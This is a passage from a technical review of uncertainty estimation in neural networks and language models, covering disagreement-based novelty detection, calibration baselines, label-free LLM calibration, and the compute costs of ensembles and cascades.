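TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 share a few classes, so the near-perfect AUROC suggests that Yu and Aizawa's heads learned to recognise which collection an image came from, not only its class. New classes within one collection, such as a new disease in a hospital's X-rays, are a harder test. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020) developed a method for this case in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*.

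The method starts with several copies of a trained classifier and a batch of unlabelled images. It gives the whole batch a different arbitrary label for each copy, such as "cat" for one and "dog" for another. Each copy then trains on both this batch and the correctly labelled images. Training stops when accuracy on separate familiar images is highest.

Stopping training early confines the disagreement to unfamiliar inputs. An unlabelled photograph of a dog resembles many labelled dogs, so a copy is slow to learn the false label "cat" for it. No labelled examples contradict the same label for a lorry, so the copy learns it quickly. If training stops at the right moment, all the copies still label the dog correctly but give the lorry different labels. Țifrea and colleagues prove that such a moment exists for a simple network if the data form well-separated clusters of similar size.

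The experiment compared three copies with Yu and Aizawa's two-headed method and with an ordinary ensemble of five networks. The table gives AUROC for detecting new classes.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary ensemble | Two heads | Copies with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| House-number digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
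| Five CIFAR-10 classes | The other five | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Fifty CIFAR-100 classes | The other fifty | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The two-headed method was excellent at detecting inputs from a different dataset, but worse than an ordinary ensemble at detecting new classes from the same dataset. The early-stopping method did best in all three harder tests, though its lead on CIFAR-100 was small. It also worked well with two copies of the model, so it suits a two-branch system. On a set of medical tests, its average AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best competing method.

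The method also failed on one collection of chest X-rays with new diseases, where five copies had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. It needs a batch that already contains some examples of the new class, and then more training. It can therefore find further cases in an outbreak, but it is unsuitable for detecting an isolated anomaly or deciding immediately about the first case.

Pretraining can give a better signal than disagreement if it covers the relevant subjects. Țifrea and colleagues compared five copies with a single vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection that includes the CIFAR classes. The transformer did better on the split CIFAR-10 classes (AUROC 0.97 against 0.93) and on the split CIFAR-100 classes (0.90 against 0.82). On retina scans, which look very different from its pretraining images, its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.91 for the copies.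 The comparison favoured the transformer, because the researchers reported its best result from three detection scores on each dataset.

Training for disagreement also makes the copies sensitive to changes that may not affect the answer. On CIFAR-10 images with mild distortions, early stopping raised the average AUROC for recognising the distorted images from 0.68 to 0.96. With early stopping, the method also distinguished CIFAR-10 from a second dataset intended to be equivalent, with an AUROC of 0.76. Țifrea and colleagues point out that a classifier may still label such images correctly, so a developer may not want to flag them all.

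If disagreement is very sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, it can lower confidence too far. Suppose accuracy is 95% on clear photographs and 85% on slightly blurred ones. Average confidence on the blurred photographs should then fall to 0.85. Two branches trained to disagree on every blurred photograph could detect the blur perfectly and still push confidence far below that. Their disagreement would show that the inputs had changed, but measuring how much accuracy has fallen requires labelled examples from the new conditions.

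## How much calibration gain survives a fair comparison

Lowering confidence when two branches disagree can improve calibration even if the disagreements are random. Many networks are overconfident, so almost any rule that lowers their confidence brings it closer to their accuracy. To show that the disagreement itself helps, researchers have to compare the rule with four simpler alternatives:

- A single branch, recalibrated on the same labelled data. If it does as well, the second branch is unnecessary.
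- The plain average of the branches. Averaging already lowers confidence where they differ, so an extra discount has to improve on that.
- The same discount for every input, chosen to give the same average confidence as the rule. This shows how much of the gain comes from the level of confidence alone.
- The same rule with the disagreement scores shuffled between inputs. If calibration stays as good, it didn't matter which inputs the branches disagreed on.

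Some published comparisons leave out temperature-scaled single networks. Rahaman and Thiery, for instance, fitted a temperature only to their ensembles.

### An example with 100 answers

Suppose one branch of a model gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 70 are right. A second branch agrees with 60 of the answers, of which 54 (90%) are right, and disagrees with the other 40, of which 16 (40%) are right. The table compares five ways to set the confidence. The Brier score here counts one squared error per answer. In the row for averaging, the second branch is assumed to give the first branch's answer a probability of 0.9 when it agrees and 0.2 when it doesn't.

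| Method | Confidence, agreed answers | Confidence, disputed answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Same cut for every answer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Plain average of the branches | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Cut for disputed answers only | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.15 |
| The same cut, shuffled between answers | 0.90 or 0.40 | 0.90 or 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

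Lowering confidence to 0.7 on every answer and lowering it to 0.4 on only the disputed answers both give an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. The second method has the better Brier score because it also separates right answers from wrong ones, raising the AUROC for errors from 0.5 to 0.79.

Plain averaging achieves about 85% of the improvement in Brier score from 0.21 to 0.15. A rule that gives disagreement its own weight can add only the rest.

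In the shuffled version, 40 answers chosen at random get a confidence of 0.4. The average confidence is still 0.70, which matches the overall accuracy, but both ECE and the Brier score are worse than with no correction. If the developer fits the two confidences to labelled data after shuffling, both confidences come out at 0.7 and the Brier score returns to 0.21. Uninformative disagreement therefore does little harm if its weight is fitted to enough labelled data, but a discount fixed in advance makes the scores worse.

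In this example, recalibrating the first branch alone can do no better than the uniform cut, because all its answers have the same confidence. Real models are often less confident on answers where a second branch disagrees, so recalibration can provide much of the benefit, as it did in the two-precision study. For the same reason, a shuffling test should swap scores only between inputs with similar confidence.

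### Uniform and error-specific cuts in confidence

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured whether a second check lowers confidence on all answers or mainly on wrong ones. They had AI agents attempt 100 programming tasks. A reviewing agent built on the same model then read each proposed code change and estimated the probability that it worked. In one version, the reviewer only judged whether the change was correct. In the other, they told it to look for bugs first. The signal is the second estimate itself, not the disagreement between the two estimates, but the same test applies to any method that lowers confidence.

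The agents succeeded on 35 tasks with GPT-5.2-Codex, 22 with Gemini 3 Pro and 27 with Claude Opus 4.5. The ordinary reviewers' average estimates were 73%, 77% and 61%, respectively. The table shows what changed when the reviewers looked for bugs.

| Model | Fall in confidence, successes | Fall in confidence, failures | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 42% → 30% |
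| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 66% → 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 37% → 24% |

With GPT, confidence fell by almost the same amount on successes and failures, so the lower ECE came from a uniform shift. Ordinary recalibration lowered ECE much more. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert raw confidence into a probability, reduced the original reviewer's ECE to 1%. ECE would probably be higher on new tasks, because chance alone would usually produce an ECE above 1% in a sample of 100.

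With Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failures than on successes, as it should if the second check is useful, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). Kaddour and colleagues treat these two results as a real improvement in the signal. The AUROC figures support that only weakly, because each has a margin of error of more than 0.1.

A developer who knew each agent's success rate and used it as the confidence for every task would have had better Brier scores than the bug-hunting reviewers: 0.23 versus 0.31 for GPT, 0.17 versus 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.20 versus 0.26 for Claude. This constant estimate can't distinguish failures from successes, but the comparison shows how much of the reviewers' error came from their overall level of confidence.

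Another experiment is closer to moderation. It combined the review with an estimate that an agent made before any code existed. Taking the lower of the two estimates reduces confidence only where they differ. Compared with the ordinary review alone, this cut ECE from 42% to 32% for GPT and from 37% to 31% for Claude, but AUROC fell by 0.01 for both. Taking the higher estimate worsened calibration, raising ECE to 44% for GPT and 46% for Claude, but was better for finding failures, with the best AUROC of any method for both models (0.68 and 0.65).

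Kaddour and colleagues conclude that when two estimates disagree, the more cautious one is usually right. But most attempts failed, so the lower estimate would usually be closer to the truth even if neither contained any information about the task.

### Ensembles against recalibrated single networks

*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* gives figures for directly comparing an ensemble with a recalibrated single network. The researchers trained four networks each for CIFAR-10 and NCI1 (4,110 chemical compounds in two classes), and eight each for Covertype (predicting forest type from map data) and AG News. For the results below, they held out 5% of the training data to fit the temperatures. They chose the "shared temperature" to suit the pooled prediction and applied it to every network before averaging.

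| Task | Single network, own temperature: ECE, NLL | Plain average: ECE, NLL | Average, shared temperature: ECE, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9%, 0.161 | 0.9%, 0.134 | 0.5%, 0.133 |
| NCI1 | 5.0%, 0.465 | 2.8%, 0.440 | 3.9%, 0.443 |
| Covertype | 0.2%, 0.090 | 0.3%, 0.086 | 0.2%, 0.086 |
| AG News | 1.6%, 0.289 | 2.1%, 0.235 | 2.1%, 0.234 |

The recalibrated single network matched or beat the plain average on ECE in three of the four tasks, so the ensembles' confidence was usually no closer to their accuracy than the single network's was. The plain average had better negative log-likelihood (NLL) on all four tasks, by 4–19%, partly because its answers were more accurate. On AG News, for example, averaging cut the error rate from 9.7% to 7.5%.

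On NCI1, fitting a temperature made ECE worse for both the single network and the average. The held-out set contained only about 160 compounds, but ECE still got worse for the average with four times as many. The fit minimised NLL, which does not guarantee a lower ECE.

Plain averaging needs no labelled data for calibration, so it leaves more for training. Increasing the held-out share of CIFAR-10 from 1% to 20% raised the ensemble's error rate from 4.08% to 4.65%. The researchers recommend holding out 1–5%. A fair comparison also has to give both methods the same labelled data in total.

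Averaging helps less when the single network is well tuned, so a badly tuned baseline can make a second branch look much more valuable than it is. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Without it, averaging cut ECE from 5.8% to 1.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 10.3% to 2.9% on AG News. With the weight decay that worked best for a single network, averaging cut ECE only from 1.2% to 0.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.5% to 2.0% on AG News.

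Using one member of the ensemble as the baseline can also be unfair. The researchers tried ending training when the pooled prediction stopped improving, rather than at each network's own best point. Training lasted longer and the ensembles improved, but the individual networks generally became less well calibrated. A baseline taken from such an ensemble is poorly calibrated partly because it was trained to suit the ensemble. Conversely, settings chosen for a single network can make an ensemble perform worse. On CIFAR-10, choosing the weight decay for the ensemble reduced its ECE from 0.9% to 0.6%.

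### Six networks for brain scans

*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (Asare, 2026) compared averaged networks with recalibrated single networks on 1,600 brain scans. Six networks of different designs sorted the scans into three tumour types and a no-tumour class. Asare fitted a temperature to each network on separate validation images, then averaged the resulting probabilities.

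The average had an ECE of 1.9%, compared with 3.1–4.3% for the recalibrated networks. Its accuracy was 95.4%, statistically indistinguishable from the best network's 95.6%. All six networks misclassified the same 52 images. These made up most of each network's 71–88 errors, so averaging could correct few answers.

The better ECE may be partly due to poorly fitted temperatures for the single networks. The networks were right on 98–99% of the validation images but only about 95% of the test images. All the fitted temperatures were between 0.58 and 0.64, which raised confidence to suit the easier validation images. On the test images, this lowered every network's ECE but worsened its NLL. If the recalibrated networks were then too confident, any method that lowered their confidence, including averaging, would have helped.

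NLL gives a fairer comparison. The average scored 0.207, while the best single network scored 0.228 before recalibration and 0.234 after it, so averaging was ahead by at least 9%. Even this may overstate the benefit. ViT-L/16 had nearly the same NLL at a temperature of 1 (0.232) as at its fitted temperature of 0.64 (0.234). Because NLL is U-shaped in temperature, some temperature in between must have given a lower NLL than either, which would have brought the single network closer to the average's score.

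There is also some evidence that combining the networks improved the ranking of answers. Asare tested a weighted average, with weights fitted on the validation images. On the 80% of scans where it was most confident, its accuracy was 99.8% (about 3 errors), compared with 99.1% (about 11 errors) for the best single network. But the best single network was slightly more accurate when only the least confident 5% of scans were set aside.

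The test images were not fully independent of the training data, since 36% had a near-duplicate there. Asare therefore also used 1,675 scans from another collection, after removing the images that duplicated the first one:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16, the best network on these scans | 95.0% | 3.1% |
| MedSigLIP-448, the best network on the validation images | 77.6% | 20.5% |
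| Plain average of six | 95.0% | 4.3% |
| Weighted average of six | 78.3% | 14.5% |

The plain average was slightly less well calibrated than ViT-L/16, but a developer could not have known beforehand which network would do best. Someone choosing by validation accuracy would have picked MedSigLIP-448, which did far worse than the plain average when conditions changed. The weighted average failed for the same reason, since fitting gave MedSigLIP-448 71% of the weight.

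### Calibration without labels

The recalibration methods so far all need labelled examples. Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA) uses a second model instead. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) observes that a language model is often better calibrated after pretraining than after the further training that makes it a useful assistant. DACA therefore fits a temperature that brings the finished model's probabilities close to those of its pretrained base.

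Questions on which the two models disagree distort this fit. Suppose every question has two options and the finished model always gives its answer a probability of 0.95. On 70% of the questions, the base model gives the same answer 0.75. On the other 30%, it gives that answer only 0.40, so it favours the other option. No temperature can bring 0.95 below 0.5, so a higher temperature always fits the disputed questions better. DACA therefore ignores them.

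SupportCal, a method from a different group, keeps them but gives them less weight. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, calculate the weight of a disputed question by multiplying two numbers:

- The base model's probability for the finished model's answer, divided by its probability for its own favourite. In the example, this is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67.
- The average of the same ratio across several other pretrained models of similar size.

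If the second number is 0.6, the weight is 0.4. Questions on which the finished model and its base agree have a weight of 1. The fit minimises the weighted average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. In this example, the finished model always has the same confidence, so the result is the weighted average of the base model's probabilities for its answers.

| Weight of disputed questions | Fitted temperature | Confidence after fitting |
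|---|---|---|
| 0, as in DACA | 2.7 | 75.0% |
| 0.4, as in SupportCal | 3.5 | 69.9% |
| 1, the same as other questions | 4.9 | 64.5% |

The best weight for questions on which the two disagree depends on how often the finished model gets them right. Suppose it is right on 75% of the agreed questions. If it is right on 60% of the disputed ones, its overall accuracy is 70.5%, and SupportCal's weight is almost exactly right. If it is right on 75% of the disputed ones, DACA's weight is almost exactly right. If it is right on only 35%, its overall accuracy is 63%, and the disputed questions should have full weight. Without labels, a developer can't tell which case applies.

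The fit can fail when the two models disagree strongly. In this example, if the base model gave the finished model's answers an average probability below 0.5, the best temperature would be infinite and every answer would have a confidence of 50%. *SupportCal* gives the exact condition for avoiding this with any number of options. Giving less weight to questions where the base model most strongly contradicts the finished one makes the failure less likely.

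The typical finished model disagreed with its base on 29% of questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on 47% in MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. Experiments support the idea that some of these disputed questions help calibration. When the researchers gradually restored them to the fit at full weight, ECE fell until about 40–60% were included, then rose.

DACA alone achieved most of SupportCal's improvement over uncalibrated models. For Llama-3-8B on MedMCQA, DACA cut ECE from 23.1% to 3.0%, and SupportCal cut it to 2.8%. The two methods differed most where the fit was weaker, as with Gemma3-4B, where DACA cut ECE from 50.4% to 9.2% and SupportCal cut it to 2.9%. Average ECE over 12 models on MedMCQA was 6.65% with DACA and 5.07% with SupportCal. Over seven models on MathQA, the averages were 7.79% and 5.70%. SupportCal had lower ECE for every model on both datasets,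 except for one model in one of the two MathQA settings, where its ECE was 0.03 points higher.

These results don't show that SupportCal's individual weights matter. Restoring a random 40% of the disputed questions at full weight has about the same effect as giving all of them a weight of 0.4. SupportCal should therefore be compared with the best uniform weight rather than with DACA's weight of zero. SupportCal also selects the group of other pretrained models that gives the finished model's answers the most support on disputed questions. If those models share the finished model's mistakes, they will support its wrong answers too. The main comparison doesn't include a temperature fitted to labelled data, so it doesn't show how much worse calibration is without labels.

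Both methods use disagreement to fit a single temperature for all inputs, which sets the overall level of confidence without identifying which answers should get less. A developer therefore needs the second model only during fitting.

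## What a second branch costs

A developer who wants to lower confidence on individual answers has to keep using the second branch after fitting. The cost depends on how much of the first branch the second one reuses and how often the second one runs. The table gives approximate extra costs relative to a single network.

| Second branch | Training | Weights in memory | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
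| Separate network of the same size | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copy that splits off halfway through training | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Second head on a shared trunk | One head | One head | One head |
| Separate network a tenth of the size | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Same network with a changed input | None | None | 100% |
| Separate network, run on a fifth of inputs | 100% | 100% | 20% on average |

The cheaper constructions tend to share more errors. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured this for small language models that shared the start of their training and then saw the remaining text in different orders. Their measure of disagreement was the amount by which averaging the logits lowered the models' negative log-likelihood (NLL). Compared with fully separate training, they found

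share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (share of training in common)^0.445

Splitting halfway saves a quarter of the pair's training compute but loses 63% of the disagreement. Splitting after 90% would save 45% and lose about 82%, although that is later than any split tested. Training only small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) from a late split cut the disagreement by a further factor of two to four. Saving memory can also reduce disagreement, as it did when Zamyatin and colleagues tested BatchEnsemble.

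The delay a second branch adds depends on the hardware. In *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, Xia and Bouganis (2023) ran ResNet-50 image classifiers on an ordinary processor. One network took 39.7 milliseconds per image, and two in sequence took 84.2. Running both at once on separate devices would avoid most of the extra delay, but not the extra computation.

Fitting a weight for disagreement also takes labelled data, which meant at least a few hundred cases in Azizi's simulations.

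### Right answers withheld

Disagreement can also cause a system to withhold a right answer or send it to a person for needless review. In the earlier example of two models answering 100 questions, a person who reviewed all 27 disputed answers would review 12 that were already right.

Lowering the allowed error rate quickly increases the number of correct answers withheld. When Xia and Bouganis let one ResNet-50 answer the 80% of ImageNet images on which it was most confident, 12.9% of its answers were wrong. Reducing that to 5% meant answering only 54.2% of the images, which withheld about 26 more answers per 100 images, about 18 of them correct. Averaging two networks raised the share answered at 5% error to 57.5%, which recovered about three correct answers per 100 images but doubled the computation.

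Extra branches can also make a system withhold more answers. *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, compared a single model, TabICLv2, with an ensemble. The ensemble's members used three different random seeds but had learned from the same synthetic data. At 95% accuracy, the single model could answer 68.4% of cases and the ensemble only 62.1%.

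### A large model with a small sidekick

The second branch can be much smaller than the first. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, pair a large image classifier with a small "sidekick". They fine-tune the two models separately and combine their logits:

combined logits = w₁ × (large model's logits) + w₂ × (sidekick's logits)

The two weights are those that give the lowest NLL on the validation images already used to choose training settings. Finding them takes seconds once both models' outputs are saved. One possible pair of models is ConvNeXt-Base, with 89 million parameters and 84.1% accuracy on ImageNet, and a RegNet with 9 million parameters and 79.7% accuracy. The RegNet adds about 11% to the computation.

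Suppose the fitted weights are 0.9 for the large model and 0.3 for the sidekick, and the large model gives class A a probability of 0.9. If the sidekick also gives A 0.9, the combined probability is 0.93. If the sidekick gives A only 0.3, the combined probability is 0.85, or 0.66 with equal weights of 0.5. Unlike JUCAL, the method has no separate weight for disagreement, so the sidekick affects confidence only through the weighted sum. If the sidekick is useless, the fit can set its weight to 0 and the large model's to 1, which leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged.

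The four large models were ConvNeXt-Base, SwinV2-Base, EfficientNet-V2-L and a CLIP ViT-B, so they included both convolutional networks and transformers. The sidekicks came from families such as ResNet, RegNet and ShuffleNet. There were five test sets:

- ImageNet.
- ImageNet V2, a newer collection with the same classes, on which models are less accurate.
- Caltech 256, which has photographs of objects in 256 classes.
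- iWildCam, which has photographs of animals from automatic cameras.
- iWildCam-OOD, which has photographs from cameras in other places.

Adding a sidekick did little to improve the large models' expected calibration error (ECE), which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the success of the temperature scaling they had already applied. But the sidekick did improve the ranking of answers by confidence. AUROC for errors rose in almost all cases, even when the sidekick used negligible computation, and larger sidekicks did not consistently raise it more. The pairs could also answer more images at 98% accuracy, and their average error across all possible shares of images withheld was lower.

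With 10–20% more computation, accuracy, uncertainty and selective classification improved by up to 10–15%. The paper's summary chart shows improvement as a share of the distance to a perfect score, so a 10% improvement would raise an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.865. Accuracy improved consistently once the sidekick added at least 10% to the computation. Smaller sidekicks did not improve accuracy and occasionally reduced it slightly.

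In the unweighted ablation, where both models had a weight of 0.5, pairs with very small sidekicks were significantly less accurate than the large model alone. The fitted weights avoided this by favouring the large model, by up to seven to one on Caltech 256, and became more equal as the sidekick grew.

The uncertainty-only version kept the large model's answer and used the combined probability of that answer as its confidence. Its AUROC rose by a similar amount, so the improvement did not come only from corrected answers. The sidekick also helped identify which of the large model's answers were wrong. This ablation doesn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of the sidekick's own uncertainty, because both lower the combined probability.

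The experiments covered only image classification. The number of arithmetic operations predicted speed less closely for pairs than for single models (R² of 0.80 against 0.94), so 10% more computation may not reduce speed by exactly 10%.

### Running the second branch only on some inputs

A system that runs the second branch on a share *s* of inputs has an average cost of

cost of first branch + s × cost of second branch

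With two equal networks and *s* = 0.2, the average input takes 1.2 times the compute of running one network. But the developer still has to train and store both networks, and some inputs take twice as long.

Systems that run a second branch selectively usually do so when confidence in the first is low. *Wisdom of Committees* (Wang, Kondratyuk et al., 2020) studies cascades of image classifiers that work this way. The first network answers alone if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise the next network runs, and the cascade averages their logits and checks the confidence again. Developers choose the thresholds on held-out images after training.

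One cascade of four networks matched the accuracy of the large EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet with 5.4 times less computation on average. It stopped after the first and smallest network on 67.3% of images and used all four on 5.5%. The cascade also cut the average delay on a specialised chip from 126.6 to 23.2 milliseconds.

Average computation per image can be low even when difficult images need a lot. The table compares EfficientNet-B5 with two cascades of similar accuracy, one of which had a limit on the computation for any single image.

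| Model | Accuracy | Average operations (billions) | Maximum for one image (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.3% | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Cascade | 83.4% | 3.4 | 14.2 |
| Cascade with a limit | 83.3% | 3.6 | 9.8 |

A low-confidence trigger saves computation by skipping the second branch when the first is confident, but moderation is meant to help with answers that are confident and wrong. If the first branch gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, the second branch never runs and can't lower that probability. Such errors can be common, as they were in the two-precision study. A developer can estimate how many errors the trigger misses by also running the second branch on a random sample of confident answers.

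For systems that withhold doubtful answers, Xia and Bouganis run the second network only when the first one's confidence is close to the threshold for answering. Suppose the system answers when confidence is above 0.8. It will probably withhold an answer at 0.3 whatever the second network predicts, so running that network wastes computation. At 0.81, the second network could change the decision. In their main experiments, they ran the second network on the 10% of images just above the threshold and the 10% just below it.

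This produced most of the benefit of a full pair. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a Packed Ensemble for comparison.

| Method | Images answered at 5% error | Operations per image (billions) | Images per second | Delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 4.09 | 826 | 39.7 |
| Two networks on every image | 57.5% | 8.18 | 439 | 84.2 |
| Second network near the threshold | 57.0% | 4.91 | 687 | 50.6 |
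| Packed Ensemble with four slices | 53.7% | 9.29 | 335 | 67.6 |

Running the second network only on images near the threshold gave 85% of the full pair's gain for 20% more computation than one network. The Packed Ensemble used more computation than two full networks and answered fewer images than a single network, so putting the branches inside one network does not always reduce computation.

The method still leaves very confident errors unchecked. It can also slow down when conditions change, as it sometimes did when half the test images belonged to new classes and more images fell near the threshold. Resetting the range from the confidence levels on the new images, without using labels, restored the speed.

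A low-confidence trigger also wastes computation when the second model can't correct the answer. To avoid this, Warren and Dras (2025) trained a rule to predict when a small language model is wrong and a larger one is right, in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*. The rule uses the small model's internal layers and a tiny extra model that estimates the large model's confidence from the question alone. With Llama 2 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, it sent up to 42.5% fewer questions to the larger model. Training the rule requires labelled questions that both models have answered.

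That rule suits a system that replaces the small model's answers, but it could miss useful disagreements. If both models give different wrong answers, passing the question on does not improve accuracy, but the disagreement would still justify lower confidence.

### Spending the same budget another way

A developer could spend the extra computation on a larger single model or on a second pass through the same model with a changed input. Wang and colleagues compared these options on ImageNet. Every option in the table has about the same accuracy as EfficientNet-B7, 84.1%.

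| Method | Average operations (billions) |
|---|---|
| One EfficientNet-B7 | 37 |
| One B6, with a second pass at higher resolution for doubtful images | 22.8 |
| Two B5 networks on every image | 20.5 |
| Cascade of one B3 and up to three B5 networks | about 7 |

The second pass saved less computation than the cascade, but it requires training and storing only one network. *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (2020) found that an ensemble of two EfficientNet-B3 networks was more accurate than one B4 and used less computation. However, Wang and colleagues found that single models did better at small compute budgets than ensembles that ran every network. They suggest that small networks make many of the same errors, which averaging can't remove.

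Xia and Bouganis found a similar pattern when they measured how many images a system could classify at 5% error. Pairs of networks did slightly worse than larger single networks at low compute budgets and better at high ones. Running the second network only on images with scores near the threshold did better than a larger network at every budget they tested. A second network also reduced errors in detecting images from new classes more reliably than a larger network did. That detector averaged the networks' energy scores, so the gain is not evidence that a disagreement score helps.

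The larger network that matched a four-member ensemble in Abe and colleagues' experiments used more computation than the ensemble, because widening a convolutional network fourfold multiplies its computation by roughly 16.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles of two or three language models with single models that had the same total number of parameters or used the same training compute. Most of the ensembles had a higher (worse) negative log-likelihood on ordinary text, though the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. Ensembles did better on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas, where their members disagreed more.

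One comparison shows how much the definition of an equal budget matters:

| Model | Training text (billions of tokens) | NLL per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of 371 million parameters, averaged | 29.5 each | 0.5594 |
| One model of 759 million | 29.5 | 0.5650 |
| One model of 598 million | 36.7 | 0.5594 |

The pair beat a single model of about the same total size trained on the same text. It tied with a smaller model trained on more text using the same amount of computation, and that smaller model needs about 20% less computation per answer. None of the models had finished its planned training, so these results may not hold for fully trained models.

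Ravanbakhsh and colleagues expect pairs to overtake single models eventually. In the five families of public models they fitted, doubling the models' size cut disagreement by 8–13% and the error left after averaging by 15–20%, so averaging removed a growing share of the total error. But the size at which they predict pairs will overtake single models is very uncertain. It was between 20 and 750 billion parameters per model for one family at equal training compute, and between 2.9 trillion and 1.6 quadrillion for another with equal data and total parameters.

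The result also depends on how wide the single models are allowed to be. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) fixed the amount of training data and found that, at large budgets, ensembles beat single models of up to a certain width. When the single models could be up to 16 times wider, the widest one beat ensembles of up to 32 of the narrower models.

Even when a larger model has a lower NLL, a second branch might still help find errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how well disagreement predicted the gap between a model's next-token probabilities and those of a stronger model. In the largest models they tested from four public families, disagreement explained 27–54% of the variation in this gap, compared with 10–27% for one model's entropy. Disagreement required two or three models and entropy only one, so the budgets were not equal.

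Counting only the networks in the final ensemble can also understate how much training it required. JUCAL's five networks sometimes matched fifty, but Heiss and colleagues selected them from a larger pool of already trained networks. A developer can instead use more compute in training, but no more per answer, by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned copies into one network, called a model soup. Zhou and colleagues trained 32 copies of ConvNeXt-Base and combined five of them. The soup was more accurate than an ordinary model and could answer more images at 98% accuracy, and adding a sidekick improved both measures further.

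In the two-precision study, changing the input found errors better than running a second copy did, but calling a larger model made better use of the same number of weight reads. None of these experiments compared how well a larger model, a second branch and a changed input separated right answers from wrong ones with equal budgets and after recalibrating all three.
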